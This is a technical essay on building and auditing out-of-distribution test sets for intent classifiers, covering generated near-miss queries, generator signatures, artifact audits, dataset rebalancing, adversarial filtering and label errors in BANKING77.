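Word overlap and domain match are separate properties, as these invented messages to a bank's assistant show. The assistant supports only transfers and lost cards.

| | Banking | Another domain |
|---|---|---|
| Shares keywords | I found the card I reported lost | I lost the birthday card I bought for Mum |
| Shares no keywords | What's your mortgage rate? | Will it rain on Sunday? |

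The keyword pipeline mostly produces messages like the one about the birthday card. These help show whether a classifier relies on keywords, and the AUROC of 0.810 suggests that BERT often did. But a detector that only recognised whether a message was about banking would flag the birthday card message and miss the one about the card that turned up again. To test for new meaning within one domain, the builder needs messages from the banking column and should score the two columns separately.

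The pipeline also leaves sentence form uncontrolled. Every generated query is supposed to be a question, while assistant datasets contain many commands. If a fraction q of the ID queries are questions and all of the OOD ones are, a detector that simply flags questions has

AUROC = (1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2

With q = 0.4, that is 0.80. Nothing in particular would lead a confidence-based detector trained only on supported queries to use this cue, but a detector trained on the generated queries could learn it quickly. The 15-token limit has a similar effect if only the ID half contains longer messages.

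### Prompts that fix domain, form and length

*ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2024) keeps more of these properties fixed. Its task is to decide whether a news article answers a question. GPT-4o-mini lists facts from the article, then the pipeline blanks out a third of the list at a time and the model guesses what is missing. After several rounds, the list contains plausible claims that the article never made. The model removes any claim that the article supports, writes a question about each remaining claim, and discards questions that the article answers.

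The same model also writes answerable questions about the same article. Both kinds must be 13 to 18 words long, and both average 16. To check that the unanswerable questions stayed on topic, Peng and colleagues ran five search systems over their 2,000 articles. The systems ranked the source article first for 46% to 56% of these questions and in the top ten for 75% to 85%. They did not search with the answerable questions, though comparing the two sets of results would show how closely the two halves match.

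Some differences in style probably remain, because the instructions call for clear answerable questions and "intentionally confusing" unanswerable ones. Models also miss length limits. For example, the unanswerable question that Peng and colleagues use as their main example has 28 words. However, a classifier they built on the internal features of GPT-2, a small early language model, did no better than guessing, which suggests that these differences are at least not obvious.

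For the bank's assistant, a prompt that fixes all three properties could read:

> A bank's assistant can only transfer money and report lost cards. Here are five messages customers sent it: (five ID messages). Write one message from a customer who wants to cancel a standing order. Make it a command of exactly six words. Follow the spelling, capitals and punctuation of the five messages. Return only the message.

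The builder takes the form and length from a real ID test message. For "Move £200 to my joint account", a suitable reply from the model would be "Cancel my £40 standing order today". Repeating this for a random sample of test messages gives the OOD half nearly the same mix of forms and lengths as the ID half. A short program can count the words and reject replies of the wrong length.

The prompt also names the new request instead of leaving the model to generate something unrelated. People who know the bank can write the list of unsupported requests, and so choose the new meanings themselves. Zhang and colleagues also chose their negated intents by hand.

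Copying the lengths of individual real texts works better than specifying an average length. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compares 1,000 real queries to a Danish question-answering system with three generated sets. One generated set, made up of keyword queries, nearly matched the real average (6.5 words against 7.0) but not the spread of lengths. Single words made up 8.8% of the real queries but 0.2% of the generated ones, and queries of four to seven words made up 42% of the real set but 58% of the generated one. Only 21% of the real queries were well-formed sentences. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that human queries were shorter than generated ones in a small search collection, with 51 human queries and 31 generated.

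More detailed instructions about style do not guarantee realism. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026), a study of shopping searches, instructions about syntax made generated queries more varied but no closer to real traffic, which is mostly short keyword queries. The study recommends checking a sample by hand for missing constraints, unsupported additions and reversed directions. Reversals matter in short banking messages, where "to savings" and "from savings" differ by one word.

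### An AUROC of 0.99 after training

Li and colleagues also used the generated queries for training. They added 80% of them to BERT's training data under an extra "out of scope" label and tested on the other 20%. They did the same with the general queries. The table gives AUROCs for three of the five datasets:

| Dataset | Test queries | No OOD training data | Trained on general | Trained on generated |
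|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | General | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.989 |
| BANKING77 | Generated | 0.810 | 0.874 | 0.996 |
| CLINC150 | General | 0.968 | 0.989 | 0.981 |
| CLINC150 | Generated | 0.914 | 0.916 | 0.988 |
| HWU64 | General | 0.921 | 0.965 | 0.924 |
| HWU64 | Generated | 0.917 | 0.927 | 0.985 |

With generated queries in training, BERT's AUROC on other generated queries reached about 0.99 on all three datasets. BERT may have learned where the supported intents end, or it may have learned GPT-3.5's recognisable habits of wording (its generator signature) or that every generated query is a question.

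The human-written general queries are a partial control, because a detector that had learned only GPT-3.5's signature would gain nothing on them. On BANKING77, the AUROC on these queries rose from 0.964 to 0.989, so BERT must have learned something else as well. It may simply have learned to treat subjects other than banking as out of scope, which would help because nearly all the general queries are off-topic. On HWU64, the AUROC rose by 0.068 on generated queries and by 0.003 on general ones. Either a GPT-3.5 signature or a real difference between near misses and off-topic queries could explain this gap.

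Near copies could also have raised the scores. Each keyword pair produced up to four questions about the same intent, and a random 80/20 split puts some of them in training and others in the test set. If about half of the BANKING77 questions passed the checks, independently of one another, roughly four in five test questions would share their intent and keywords with at least one training question. Splitting the generated queries by intent would prevent this.

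Signatures are easy for a classifier to learn. Sun and colleagues' classifiers identified the right model about half the time from an answer's first token alone, compared with 20% or 25% by guessing. Shuffling the words of an answer barely lowered accuracy, so much of the signature lies in the choice of words. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) reports that a simple classifier using short sequences of letters, words and parts of speech detected machine-written text about as well as neural networks. Banking queries are shorter than chatbot answers and do not open with phrases like "Certainly!", so their signature is probably weaker. But even a weak cue is enough for a detector if it occurs in every OOD training example and in no ID one.

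### Controls for a generator signature

Suppose a detector has trained on human-written ID messages and on near misses from one model, called model A. Further test sets would then show what it has learned:

| Test set | If it learned meaning | If it learned model A's habits | If it learned machine writing in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses from another model | Flags them | Misses many | Flags them |
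| Near misses written by people | Flags them | Misses nearly all | Misses nearly all |
| ID messages written by model A | Accepts them | Flags them | Flags them |

The other model should come from a different family. Sun and colleagues could hardly tell apart texts that one model had written under different sampling settings. Their accuracy between two settings was at most 59.6%, where guessing gives 50%. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, therefore does little to change the signature. Changing the model's size helps more, but they could tell which of four sizes of Qwen had written a text with only 59.8% accuracy (guessing gives 25%), compared with 96.3% for four models from different companies.

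A detector can pass this test and still rely on signs of machine writing, because models from different companies share habits. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained a classifier to label academic texts as human, machine-written or mixed. Its accuracy was 93.7% on familiar data and 92.7% on text from generators absent from training, but fell to 72.7% when the subject area was new. A drop in accuracy on a second generator is therefore good evidence that a detector relies on signs of machine writing, but the lack of a drop is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

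Near misses written by people are more decisive, and the builder doesn't need many. Writers can work from the same list of unsupported requests the model received. With 100 such messages, a detection rate of 90% has a standard error of three percentage points. A detector that relied only on the signature would flag these messages about as often as it wrongly flags ordinary ID messages, perhaps 5% of the time, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

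ID messages from model A are even easier to get, because the builder can reuse the prompt for near misses and name a supported request instead, such as moving money to savings. The builder then computes an AUROC between the model's ID messages and its near misses. Since the same model wrote both, a detector that responds only to the model's signature scores 0.5. The generated ID messages need checking too, because a model can write a message that doesn't fit the intent it was given. *How DDAIR you?* (2026) describes a way to find ambiguous messages by comparing the embedding of each generated message with those of real examples from the intents.

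A signature can also affect detectors that have never trained on generated text. Language models tend to give high probability to text that another language model wrote, so a likelihood-based detector may score generated near misses as too familiar, which would make the test harder for reasons unrelated to meaning. For distance-based detectors, the problem may be a lack of variety. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) reports that machine-written texts lie closer together in embedding space than human ones. If the same is true of short queries, several hundred near misses from one model may contain much less information than their number suggests.

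### Data for training and data for testing

Generated examples can be useful in training even when they are unrealistic or some are mislabeled, as long as they improve results on real data. In a test set, the same faults distort the score, and nothing else in the experiment will reveal them. Several recent studies therefore generate OOD text for training and test on text from other sources.

*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) shows how badly a detector can do when authorship predicts the label in training. The paper describes a filter for off-topic questions to a bank's cash-management chatbot, trained on 250 real on-topic queries and 250 generated off-topic ones. The test set contained 200 real queries, of which 154 were on-topic. A filter that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 0.77 and a macro F1 of 0.44. (F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages it over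 the two classes.) When the off-topic training queries came from a single pass through the generator, the trained filter scored 0.73 and 0.45, about as well as one that never flagged anything. This would be expected if the filter had learned to separate real queries from generated ones, since the test set contained only real ones.

Macro F1 rose to 0.66 when they made the generated queries more realistic. A second language model compared one real query with one generated query, picked the one it classed as generated and gave reasons. A third component used those reasons to rewrite the generator's prompt. At first they also let the second model's instructions change, but it drifted into judging whether a query was harmful. That was enough to tell the queries apart, because all the generated ones were meant to break the rules and all the real ones were harmless. A builder using this method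 for a test set should have the second model compare real and generated messages that are both in scope, then use the differences it finds to make the near misses more realistic.

Generated training data also seems to help less with near-OOD text than with far-OOD text. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, trained detectors on examples written by Llama 3 and tested them on existing datasets. The table shows FPR95, again the share of OOD texts that a detector wrongly accepted:

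| ID texts | OOD test texts | Trained on generated OOD | Trained on real OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | School maths problems | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online comments | ToxiGen | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Answers involving unethical behaviour | Two other categories of harm | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Answers involving unethical behaviour | Two further categories of harm | 66.4% | 50.6% |

The last two rows are the closest to a matched test, because both halves come from one dataset and differ in the kind of harm. The ToxiGen result is harder to interpret because a machine generated ToxiGen's toxic and harmless statements, while people wrote the ID comments. A detector that had learned to recognise machine writing would also do well on it.

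The information given to the generator about the test also matters. In *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write examples for each withheld class of scientific papers or encyclopedia articles, then tested on real documents from those classes. They gave the model the names of the withheld classes, so the result applies to a builder who already knows which new topics will appear. A bank usually doesn't know which new topics its customers will ask about.

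A generated near miss may also be so close that it is actually correct. In *Don't Retrieve, Generate*, Sinha (2025) trained search models with passages that a language model had written to look relevant to a query without answering it. The search models' ranking quality averaged 0.292 on a scale from 0 to 1 across ten search tasks, compared with 0.366 for models trained with passages chosen from an existing collection. Most of the generated passages had embeddings almost identical to those of the correct answer, and Sinha suspects that some did answer the query. Such passages weaken a model trained with them, and in a test set they would penalise a detector for being right. Using a larger generator did not help, since passages from a 30-billion-parameter model gave worse results than those from a 14-billion-parameter one.

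When one pipeline supplies both the training and the test data, a high score may show only that the pipeline is consistent. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, used GPT-4o to write instructions for many assistants, along with on-topic and off-topic requests to each. Detectors trained on this material had an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out examples, and again on examples from Gemini, Claude and Llama models. Because the same model wrote both kinds of request, the detectors could not separate them by authorship alone. But models may share habits in how they write off-topic requests, such as choosing a subject very far from the assistant's job, and testing on examples from other models does not rule this out.

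Their test on outside data is no clearer. They took harmless requests and attempts to bypass safety rules from a collection called JailbreakBench, and paired each with the instructions for a randomly chosen assistant. The two detectors scored 0.80 and 0.92. But a harmless request sent to a random assistant is usually off-topic too, so a perfect off-topic detector would flag both groups and could score near 0.5. A better test would pair each assistant with real requests from its own users and have people label which ones the assistant is meant to handle.

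Peng and colleagues also trained and tested on the output of one pipeline, but people checked the labels of the 216 test questions. Two annotators judged each question, two others settled disagreements, and the final labels matched the generated ones 94.9% of the time. The check did not cover style, which the training and test questions share because the same prompts produced them. Generating the roughly 19,000 questions cost about $80, so a builder can spend most of the budget on human reviewers and near misses written by people.

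## Testing for cues left by the construction

Any construction can leave an artifact, a cue that separates ID from OOD texts regardless of meaning. It might be a question mark, a range of dates or wording typical of a language model. Before scoring any detector, the builder can look for artifacts by training simple classifiers to tell the ID and OOD texts in the test set apart. Because these classifiers learn from labelled examples of both, they can find cues the builder didn't anticipate.

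### The order of the audit

The audit starts with properties that have little to do with meaning and ends with the words themselves:

1. Compare length, punctuation, sentence type (question, command or statement), date and author between the halves, one feature at a time.
2. Train a classifier on these features together, without any words.
3. Train another on function words alone, such as "the", "of" and "could".
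4. Train a third on all words.
5. List the features and words that each classifier relies on most, and read some of the texts that contain them.

A high score in step 2 usually indicates an artifact, because a new meaning rarely requires a particular length or punctuation mark. Function words are harder to judge because some of them carry meaning. "Could" mostly reflects the writer's style, but "not" can change an intent, and "when" can distinguish a question about a due date from one about an amount.

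In step 1, the builder can use a number such as length as a detector score and compute its AUROC. An AUROC of 0.2 indicates as strong a cue as 0.8, because reversing the score turns one into the other. An AUROC of 0.5 doesn't rule out a cue. For example, if half of the ID queries have five words, half have 20, and every OOD query has 12, length has an AUROC of 0.5, but a rule that flags 12-word queries makes no errors. The lengths of texts that a language model wrote to a word limit can cluster like this, so it helps to plot the lengths and to use decision trees in step 2, since they can pick out a range of values.

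To check for authorship cues, the builder should calculate what share of the texts in each half comes from people who also wrote training texts. If the share is 90% for ID and zero for OOD, a detector can do well by recognising familiar writers.

A cue can also make a test harder. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) reports very low AUROCs for plain likelihood when the newsgroup posts in one half of the test were much longer than the texts in the other half.

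Research on membership inference, the task of telling whether a text was in a model's training data, has run into the same problem. Its test sets also compare two groups of texts that should differ in only one respect. *SoK* (2024), a review of that field, audits several of these test sets with random forests, which combine many small decision trees. It trains the forests on 80% of each dataset and tests them on the rest, using only words that occur in at least 5% of the training documents.

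| Dataset | AUROC | Some of the most predictive words |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia excerpts about events | 0.994 | 2014, 2023, 2022 |
| Copyrighted books | 0.937 | didn, wasn, upon |
| Project Gutenberg books, whole | 0.997 | gutenberg, ebook, http |
| The same books without the first and last 10% | 0.889 | mediæval |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 0.596 | training, github |

The predictive words often indicate the cue. Years indicate a difference in dates, and "didn" reflects a change in how the books were formatted. The audit has to be repeated after every repair, as the Gutenberg rows show. The collectors had already matched the books' original publication years, but the standard text that Project Gutenberg adds to its ebooks had changed over time. Cutting the beginning and end of each book removed most of that text, but older formatting and vocabulary still separated the groups.

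"Github" is different because it suggests that researchers' subjects had changed. In an OOD benchmark, such a word might be part of the new meaning. If a bank's OOD queries are about home loans, "mortgage" is a legitimate difference, but "kindly" probably isn't.

### Splitting the folds

The classifiers need to be tested on texts they haven't trained on. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that some combination of words will always separate two finite groups, if only because the classifier can memorise whole texts. The usual safeguard is cross-validation, in which the builder divides the data into, say, five folds, trains on four, scores the fifth, and repeats until every fold has been scored.

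Random folds still let a classifier memorise topics. If three CLINC150 queries from a prompt about mortgages are in the training folds, the classifier can use the word "mortgage" to label the fourth. Keeping all the texts from one prompt in the same fold prevents this.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how the choice of folds affects accuracy. They trained a random forest to answer questions from VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding in video, without seeing the videos. It scored 43.0% with random folds and 38.8% when all the questions about one scene were in the same fold. Guessing the most common answers scored 34.0%, so nearly half of the forest's advantage with random folds came from patterns shared within scenes. They recommend reporting the scores from both kinds of folds.

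An OOD audit can also split the folds by class. The classifier then trains on some ID and some OOD classes and scores texts from the remaining classes, so only features shared by the OOD classes can help it. If the builder withheld classes at random from one corpus, the AUROC should be near 0.5. It can fall below that if the builder chose the withheld classes for their similarity to supported ones. For example, a query about freezing an account will look most like the supported queries about blocked accounts, and the classifier will label it ID. With only five OOD classes, each fold contains one, so the result will be unstable.

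Splitting by author stops the classifier from memorising one person's phrasing. It can also hide that the two halves of the benchmark have entirely different authors, so the count in step 1 comes first.

### Reading a bag-of-words score

The word-count classifier that Arora and colleagues used in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* is a bag-of-words model, meaning that it ignores word order. They trained it on 80% of each test set and scored the other 20%. Four of their results, with AUROC multiplied by 100, show how much the interpretation depends on the construction:

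| ID texts | OOD texts | AUROC | What could separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five news sections | The other 36 sections | 72.0 | Topic words, though many sections overlap |
| Four encyclopedia classes | The other ten classes | 99.6 | Words that the new subjects need |
| Film reviews | Reviews edited to reverse the verdict | 77.5 | Inserted praise or blame, and missing long reviews |
| Sentence pairs | Similar pairs with "and true is true" added | 99.8 | The added phrase |

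The encyclopedia classes and the sentence pairs have almost the same score for different reasons. Writing about the new subjects requires their new words, whereas "and true is true" has no bearing on how the two sentences are related. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a set has an artifact.

A low classifier score doesn't prove that a set is free of cues. Arora and colleagues call their classifier an "oracle" and use it to estimate the best achievable detection. On the news split, however, maximum softmax probability from RoBERTa reached 78.9 without any OOD training data, compared with the oracle's 72.0. The oracle probably scored lower because short news texts share few exact words, and a word-count model treats "senator" and "congressman" as unrelated. A stronger classifier might find cues that this one missed.

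A cue can also be present without a particular detector using it. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, summarised each text by nine numbers taken from inside a language model. On hateful and ordinary tweets of similar length, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both had an AUROC of 0.644. A distance-based detector that used the same nine numbers but learned only from ordinary tweets had an AUROC of 0.444, below chance. The hateful tweets were more tightly clustered, so many of them lay closer to the reference point than ordinary tweets did.

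The builder can check whether a detector responds to a cue by comparing its scores on ID texts alone. If longer ID texts consistently get higher unfamiliarity scores, a length difference between the halves will affect that detector's result.

### The ID-versus-ID control

If new meanings bring new words, the builder needs to know what score to expect from a classifier when only meaning differs. Chance is a poor standard even for groups that should be alike. *Leak It* (2026) trained a bag-of-words classifier on a membership-inference set with a known date problem and on another intended to have no shift. The AUROC was 0.970 on the first set and 0.646 on the second, where chance would be 0.5.

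A better standard is an ID-versus-ID control, in which the builder divides the ID classes into two groups and trains the same classifier to tell them apart. Both groups come from the same construction, so the result shows how well the classifier can separate texts by ordinary differences between classes. This remedy rests on reasoning and is not yet an established procedure.

Suppose a bank's corpus has ten supported intents. The builder has two candidate OOD sets, each covering five new intents. One contains withheld intents from the same corpus, and the other contains near misses from a language model. For the control, the builder divides the ten supported intents into two groups of five. There are 126 ways to do this, and the builder tries 20 of them. Each OOD set is then compared with the same groups of five ID intents, so that the classifier always has the same number of intents and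 texts to learn from. All the AUROCs below are invented:

| Comparison | Features only | Function words | All words, random folds | All words, folds split by intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID against ID (range of 20 divisions) | 0.51–0.60 | 0.53–0.64 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.42–0.58 |
| ID against withheld intents | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| ID against near misses | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The withheld intents score 0.93, but two groups of supported intents are just as easy to separate, so that score alone doesn't show that the construction left a cue. The near misses score higher than the control in every column. The strongest evidence of a cue is their score of 0.90 with folds split by intent. The classifier recognised near misses for intents it had never seen, so nearly all of the near misses must have something in common.

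Suppose the list of predictive features has the question mark at the top, and 80% of the near misses end with one, against 35% of the ID queries. A yes-or-no feature that occurs in a share p of OOD texts and q of ID texts has

AUROC = 0.5 + (p − q)/2

which is 0.725 here. Punctuation therefore explains much of the feature-only score of 0.81 but not all of it.

The control works only if the ID groups differ in meaning about as much as the OOD texts differ from the ID ones. In the encyclopedia split, separating companies and schools from artists and athletes would probably also score near 100, so the 99.6 is no cause for concern. Comparing artists with athletes would be stricter, since both groups are biographies. A corpus with two classes can be divided only one way, so it gives a single control score rather than a range. An artifact inside the ID half also raises the control score. If some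 supported intents came from phone transcripts and the rest from a chat window, the ID groups would be easy to separate, and a similar fault in the OOD half could go unnoticed.

### Matching, stratifying and regenerating

To match on length, the builder sorts texts into length bins and draws equal numbers of ID and OOD texts from each. Saghir did this for four detection scores, with ordinary text messages as ID and spam as OOD:

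| Score | AUROC before matching | AUROC after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Spread and drift of token representations (Input-D²H) | 0.919 | 0.530 |
| Distances to ID and auxiliary texts (CED-1C) | 0.890 | 0.828 |
| Distance from ID texts in the nine features | 0.828 | 0.848 |
| Variation between layers (Input-TV) | 0.528 | 0.805 |

The score that had performed best performed worst after matching. This may be partly because matching changes which texts remain in the sample. In the analysis of the nine features, matching left only 30% of the usable messages.

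In an invented example, 400 of 500 ID queries are short and 100 are long, while 50 of 500 OOD queries are short and 450 are long. Length alone then separates ID from OOD queries with an AUROC of 0.85. Matching the halves on length keeps 50 short and 100 long queries from each, or 300 of the original 1,000. Two thirds of the remaining queries are long, compared with a fifth of the original ID half, so the matched set no longer resembles the bank's ordinary traffic.

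Matching on several features at once is harder because five length bins, three sentence types and 12 months make 180 combinations, and many of them will contain texts from only one half. The builder should match first on the features that were most predictive in the audit.

Stratifying by length lets the builder keep all 1,000 queries and report one AUROC for the short ones and another for the long ones. Each score covers only texts of similar length, but the score for short queries depends on just 50 OOD texts. The builder can also stratify by sentence type, comparing questions with questions and commands with commands.

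Removing texts whose answers can be guessed from a cue is harder to control. Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules to remove the 54% of VSI-Bench's questions whose answers were easiest to guess. A video model fine-tuned on similar questions fell from 44.7% to 32.0% when it couldn't see the video, and from 57.1% to 48.7% when it could. The gap between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing 54% at random left the gap at 12.4, so the increase came from the choice of questions rather than the smaller size. The rules also removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues did not repeat their audit on the reduced set, though they advise others to do so.

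Benchmark builders can instead replace generated texts by revising the prompt. *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023) found that ChatGPT's reviews were much longer than human ones unless the prompt specified a word count. A detector trained on the longer reviews learned to classify short texts as human-written. Adding a length to the prompt is easy, but the new texts need another label check and another audit.

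| Repair | Cost in size | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Loses texts with no counterpart in the other half | Changes the mix of lengths and forms |
| Stratifying | None, but small groups give unstable scores | None |
| Dropping items | Can exceed half the set | May remove some topics far more than others |
| Regenerating | None, if the replacements pass the checks | Tightly controlled texts may differ from real messages |

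A repair can also remove a real difference. If fraud reports really are longer than balance queries, a test matched on length will contain unusually short fraud reports. The test score then measures how well a detector responds to meaning when length can't help, and it may be lower than the detector's performance in the bank.

### How SugarCrepe rebalanced generated captions

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) removed cues by balancing them. The benchmark tests models that match images with captions, and each item has a photograph, a correct caption and a wrong one. In earlier benchmarks, simple programs had produced wrong captions such as "The grass is eating the horse". Text-only models, which never saw the photographs, beat the best image models on nine of ten tasks by choosing the more plausible or grammatical caption.

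They built the new set in four steps:

1. ChatGPT wrote fluent wrong captions by replacing, swapping or adding a detail.
2. People removed any "wrong" caption that was actually true of the photograph.
3. One text-only model scored each caption for plausibility and another for grammar. For each item, they subtracted the wrong caption's score from the correct one's.
4. They placed the items on a grid with the two differences as its axes. For each cell and the cell directly opposite it through the centre, they dropped items at random from the fuller one until both had the same number.

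Suppose the correct caption is more plausible by 0.3 and more grammatical by 0.1 in 300 items, and less plausible and less grammatical by the same amounts in another 120. The procedure keeps 120 items from each group and discards the other 180, so choosing the more plausible caption is right exactly half the time. On the final 7,512 items, the plausibility model scored between 49.2% and 49.6% on every type of item, and the grammar model scored 50.0%. A builder who has pairs of ID and OOD texts, such as minimal edits, can balance length or any other measured cue in the same way.

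The balance did not extend to other text-only models. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, retested the set:

| Model | Sees the photograph | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar model used for balancing | No | 52.7% |
| Two other models from the same family | No | 67.8% and 68.5% |
| General language model (flan-t5-xl) | No | 79.5% |
| Captioning model fine-tuned on the source of the correct captions | No | 82.4% |
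| CLIP, a standard image–text model | Yes | 72.9% |

Length was one of the remaining cues. ChatGPT made some of the wrong captions by adding a detail, which lengthened them and lowered their total probability. On these items, the language model LLaMA therefore gave the correct caption the higher total probability 92% to 94% of the time. When probability was averaged per token, the correct caption scored higher 52% of the time if the added detail was an attribute and 16% of the time if it was an object.

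Udandarao and colleagues conclude that a builder should draw correct and wrong captions from the same source and not rely on filtering with a single model. For an OOD set, this is a reason to have the same people or the same language model write both halves. If the builder balances the set, the final audit needs classifiers that were not used to balance it.

### Filtering with a detector

Adversarial filtering keeps the examples that a chosen model gets wrong. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a widely used version called AFLite, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) developed it as a way to remove artifacts that nobody has identified. AFLite converts each text into an embedding, trains many small classifiers on random subsets, removes the texts that most of the classifiers label correctly, and repeats the process on the rest. *WinoGrande* trained its embedding model on 6,000 of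 its 53,000 examples, so it had to discard those 6,000 too.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, applied the idea to OOD detection. They took images from ImageNet-22K, a large collection, and removed those in the thousand classes that standard image classifiers learn. They kept the remaining images that the network ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those classes, then selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. Networks not used in the selection also failed on these images, so the test was not hard for ResNet-50 alone.

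A test can be harder for every model and still be unfair to some. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language-understanding test sets with each of 18 models. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Most of the filtered scores were within about ten points of each other, so small differences could change the ranking. The ranking also depended on which model did the filtering.

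Models that shared the filter's pre-trained base did especially badly. Nearly all dropped in rank, often by several places, and none rose. The filtered sets also contained more examples whose labels annotators disagreed about.

The same thing would happen to detectors. In this invented case, three detectors each miss 200 of 1,000 OOD texts at the same false-alarm rate, and the builder keeps only the 200 that detector A missed:

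| Detector | Misses shared with A | Texts caught before filtering | Texts caught after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which did the filtering | 200 | 80% | 0% |
| B, built on the same encoder | 120 | 80% | 40% |
| C, from another family | 40 | 80% | 80% |

The three detectors are equally good on the original set, but C appears twice as good as B on the filtered set. If A is confidence-based, the filtered set will tend to favour distance-based and likelihood-based detectors, whatever their merits.

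The safest alternative is to filter with a classifier that uses only surface cues, such as length, punctuation and function words. It can identify texts that are easy because of these cues rather than their meaning, and it is not closely related to any of the detectors being tested. The filtered benchmark still needs to be compared with one from which the same number of texts were removed at random.

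A builder who wants a harder test but knows of no particular cue can filter texts with several detectors from different families. Phang and colleagues suggest this, but note that it takes more resources and would not resolve disputed labels. The builder can also score each detector only on texts selected by other families. This removes the direct disadvantage a detector has on texts it helped select, but the detectors then face different tests, so their scores are no longer strictly comparable. In either case, the builder should report results on both the unfiltered and filtered sets.

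### Public corpora in the training data

An audit of the texts can't show whether a model was trained on them. Many public corpora are old enough that recent language models could have been trained on them, including their test texts and lists of class names.

Saghir points out that OOD means different from what the deployed system should handle, not absent from its pre-training data. A bank's assistant that supports only transfers should flag a question about mortgages even if its language model was trained on thousands of such questions. Pre-training on a subject is therefore not a problem, but the result becomes misleading when the model has learned about the benchmark itself.

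A model that remembers the source corpus can exploit that memory most easily through class names. If a prompt lists ten of CLINC's 15 banking intents, the model could supply the other five and look for queries that match them. In real use, no such list exists for the requests a bank has failed to anticipate. Language models also give higher probability to text they have memorised, so a likelihood-based detector has an advantage if the ID half comes from an old public corpus and the OOD half is newly written. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their image test becomes trivial for models trained on ImageNet-22K, the source of its OOD images.

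Confirming that a model wasn't trained on a corpus is difficult. Developers often search their training data for exact runs of words from known tests, but *SoK* notes that this misses near-duplicates, rewordings and translations. Membership inference is not a reliable substitute. On several of the datasets in the review, the word-count classifier separated the groups better than published methods that used the language model itself.

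Brown and colleagues separate prior knowledge from patterns in the test by comparing a model's scores before and after training it on the other folds. On MMMU, a set of expert-level questions about images, this training changed a small text-only model's score by only −0.7 points. But GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the images, so its success came mostly from what it had already learned. That could be general knowledge or memory of the questions, which this comparison can't separate.

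For an OOD test, the builder can rename the classes and reword the queries in both the ID and OOD halves, then see whether a detector's score falls. Rewording may also change the difficulty, so it helps to also run a detector whose underlying model is older than the corpus. If the score drops only with the newer model, memorization is a more likely explanation than difficulty. The stronger precaution is to write new ID and OOD queries from the original instructions after the model's training cutoff and keep them unpublished. This means paying for a new collection, and other researchers can't check the result without access to the texts.

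## Finding wrong and disputed labels

An audit for leftover cues takes the ID and OOD labels as given, so it cannot find mislabeled queries. Matching domain and style makes these queries more common, because the closer OOD texts are to a retained class, the more of them belong to it. A film review is clearly outside the intents a banking assistant supports, but a question about when a new card will arrive could easily fit one of them. If that question is labeled OOD, a model that correctly assigns it to the existing intent is marked wrong. Generation pipelines at least try to filter out such texts, whereas held-out classes keep the corpus's original labels.

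In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) expect the same pattern from human annotators, with more errors on items near the boundary between two classes. Near-distribution texts are close to that boundary by design.

### Potential errors in BANKING77

In *Label Errors in BANKING77*, Ying and Thomas (2022) searched the corpus's 10,003 training queries for wrong labels after their classifier did unexpectedly badly. Their first method, confident learning, trains a classifier on nine tenths of the queries, predicts labels for the rest, and repeats until every query has a prediction. It flagged 965 queries for which the classifier was confident enough in a different label. Their second method flagged 590 queries whose embeddings were very similar (cosine similarity above 0.85) but whose labels differed.

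Only 127 queries were on both lists, so the total was 1,428, or 14%. The two methods suggested the same correction for 80 of the 127. Four of the paper's examples show different kinds of problem:

| Label | Query |
|---|---|
| Card arrival | "How long will it take for me to get my card?" |
| Card delivery estimate | "Can you tell me how long it takes for a new card to come?" |
| Contactless not working | "how many days processing new card?" |
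| Card not working | "HOW LONG TO TAKE THE TIME TO SOLVE" |

The first two queries mean nearly the same thing, and neither label is plainly wrong, because the two intents overlap. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020), which introduced the corpus, acknowledges such overlap for some categories. If a builder withholds delivery estimates and keeps card arrival, the second query counts as OOD even though the assistant could answer it as well as the first. Relabelling single queries won't fix this, so the builder has to merge the two intents or keep them on the same side of the split. The third label looks like a simple mistake, and the fourth query has no clear intent.

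The 14% is the share of queries worth checking, not a confirmed error rate, because confident learning also flags hard queries that are labeled correctly, and one label in a conflicting pair may be right. Both methods can miss errors, for instance when a whole group of similar queries has the same wrong label.

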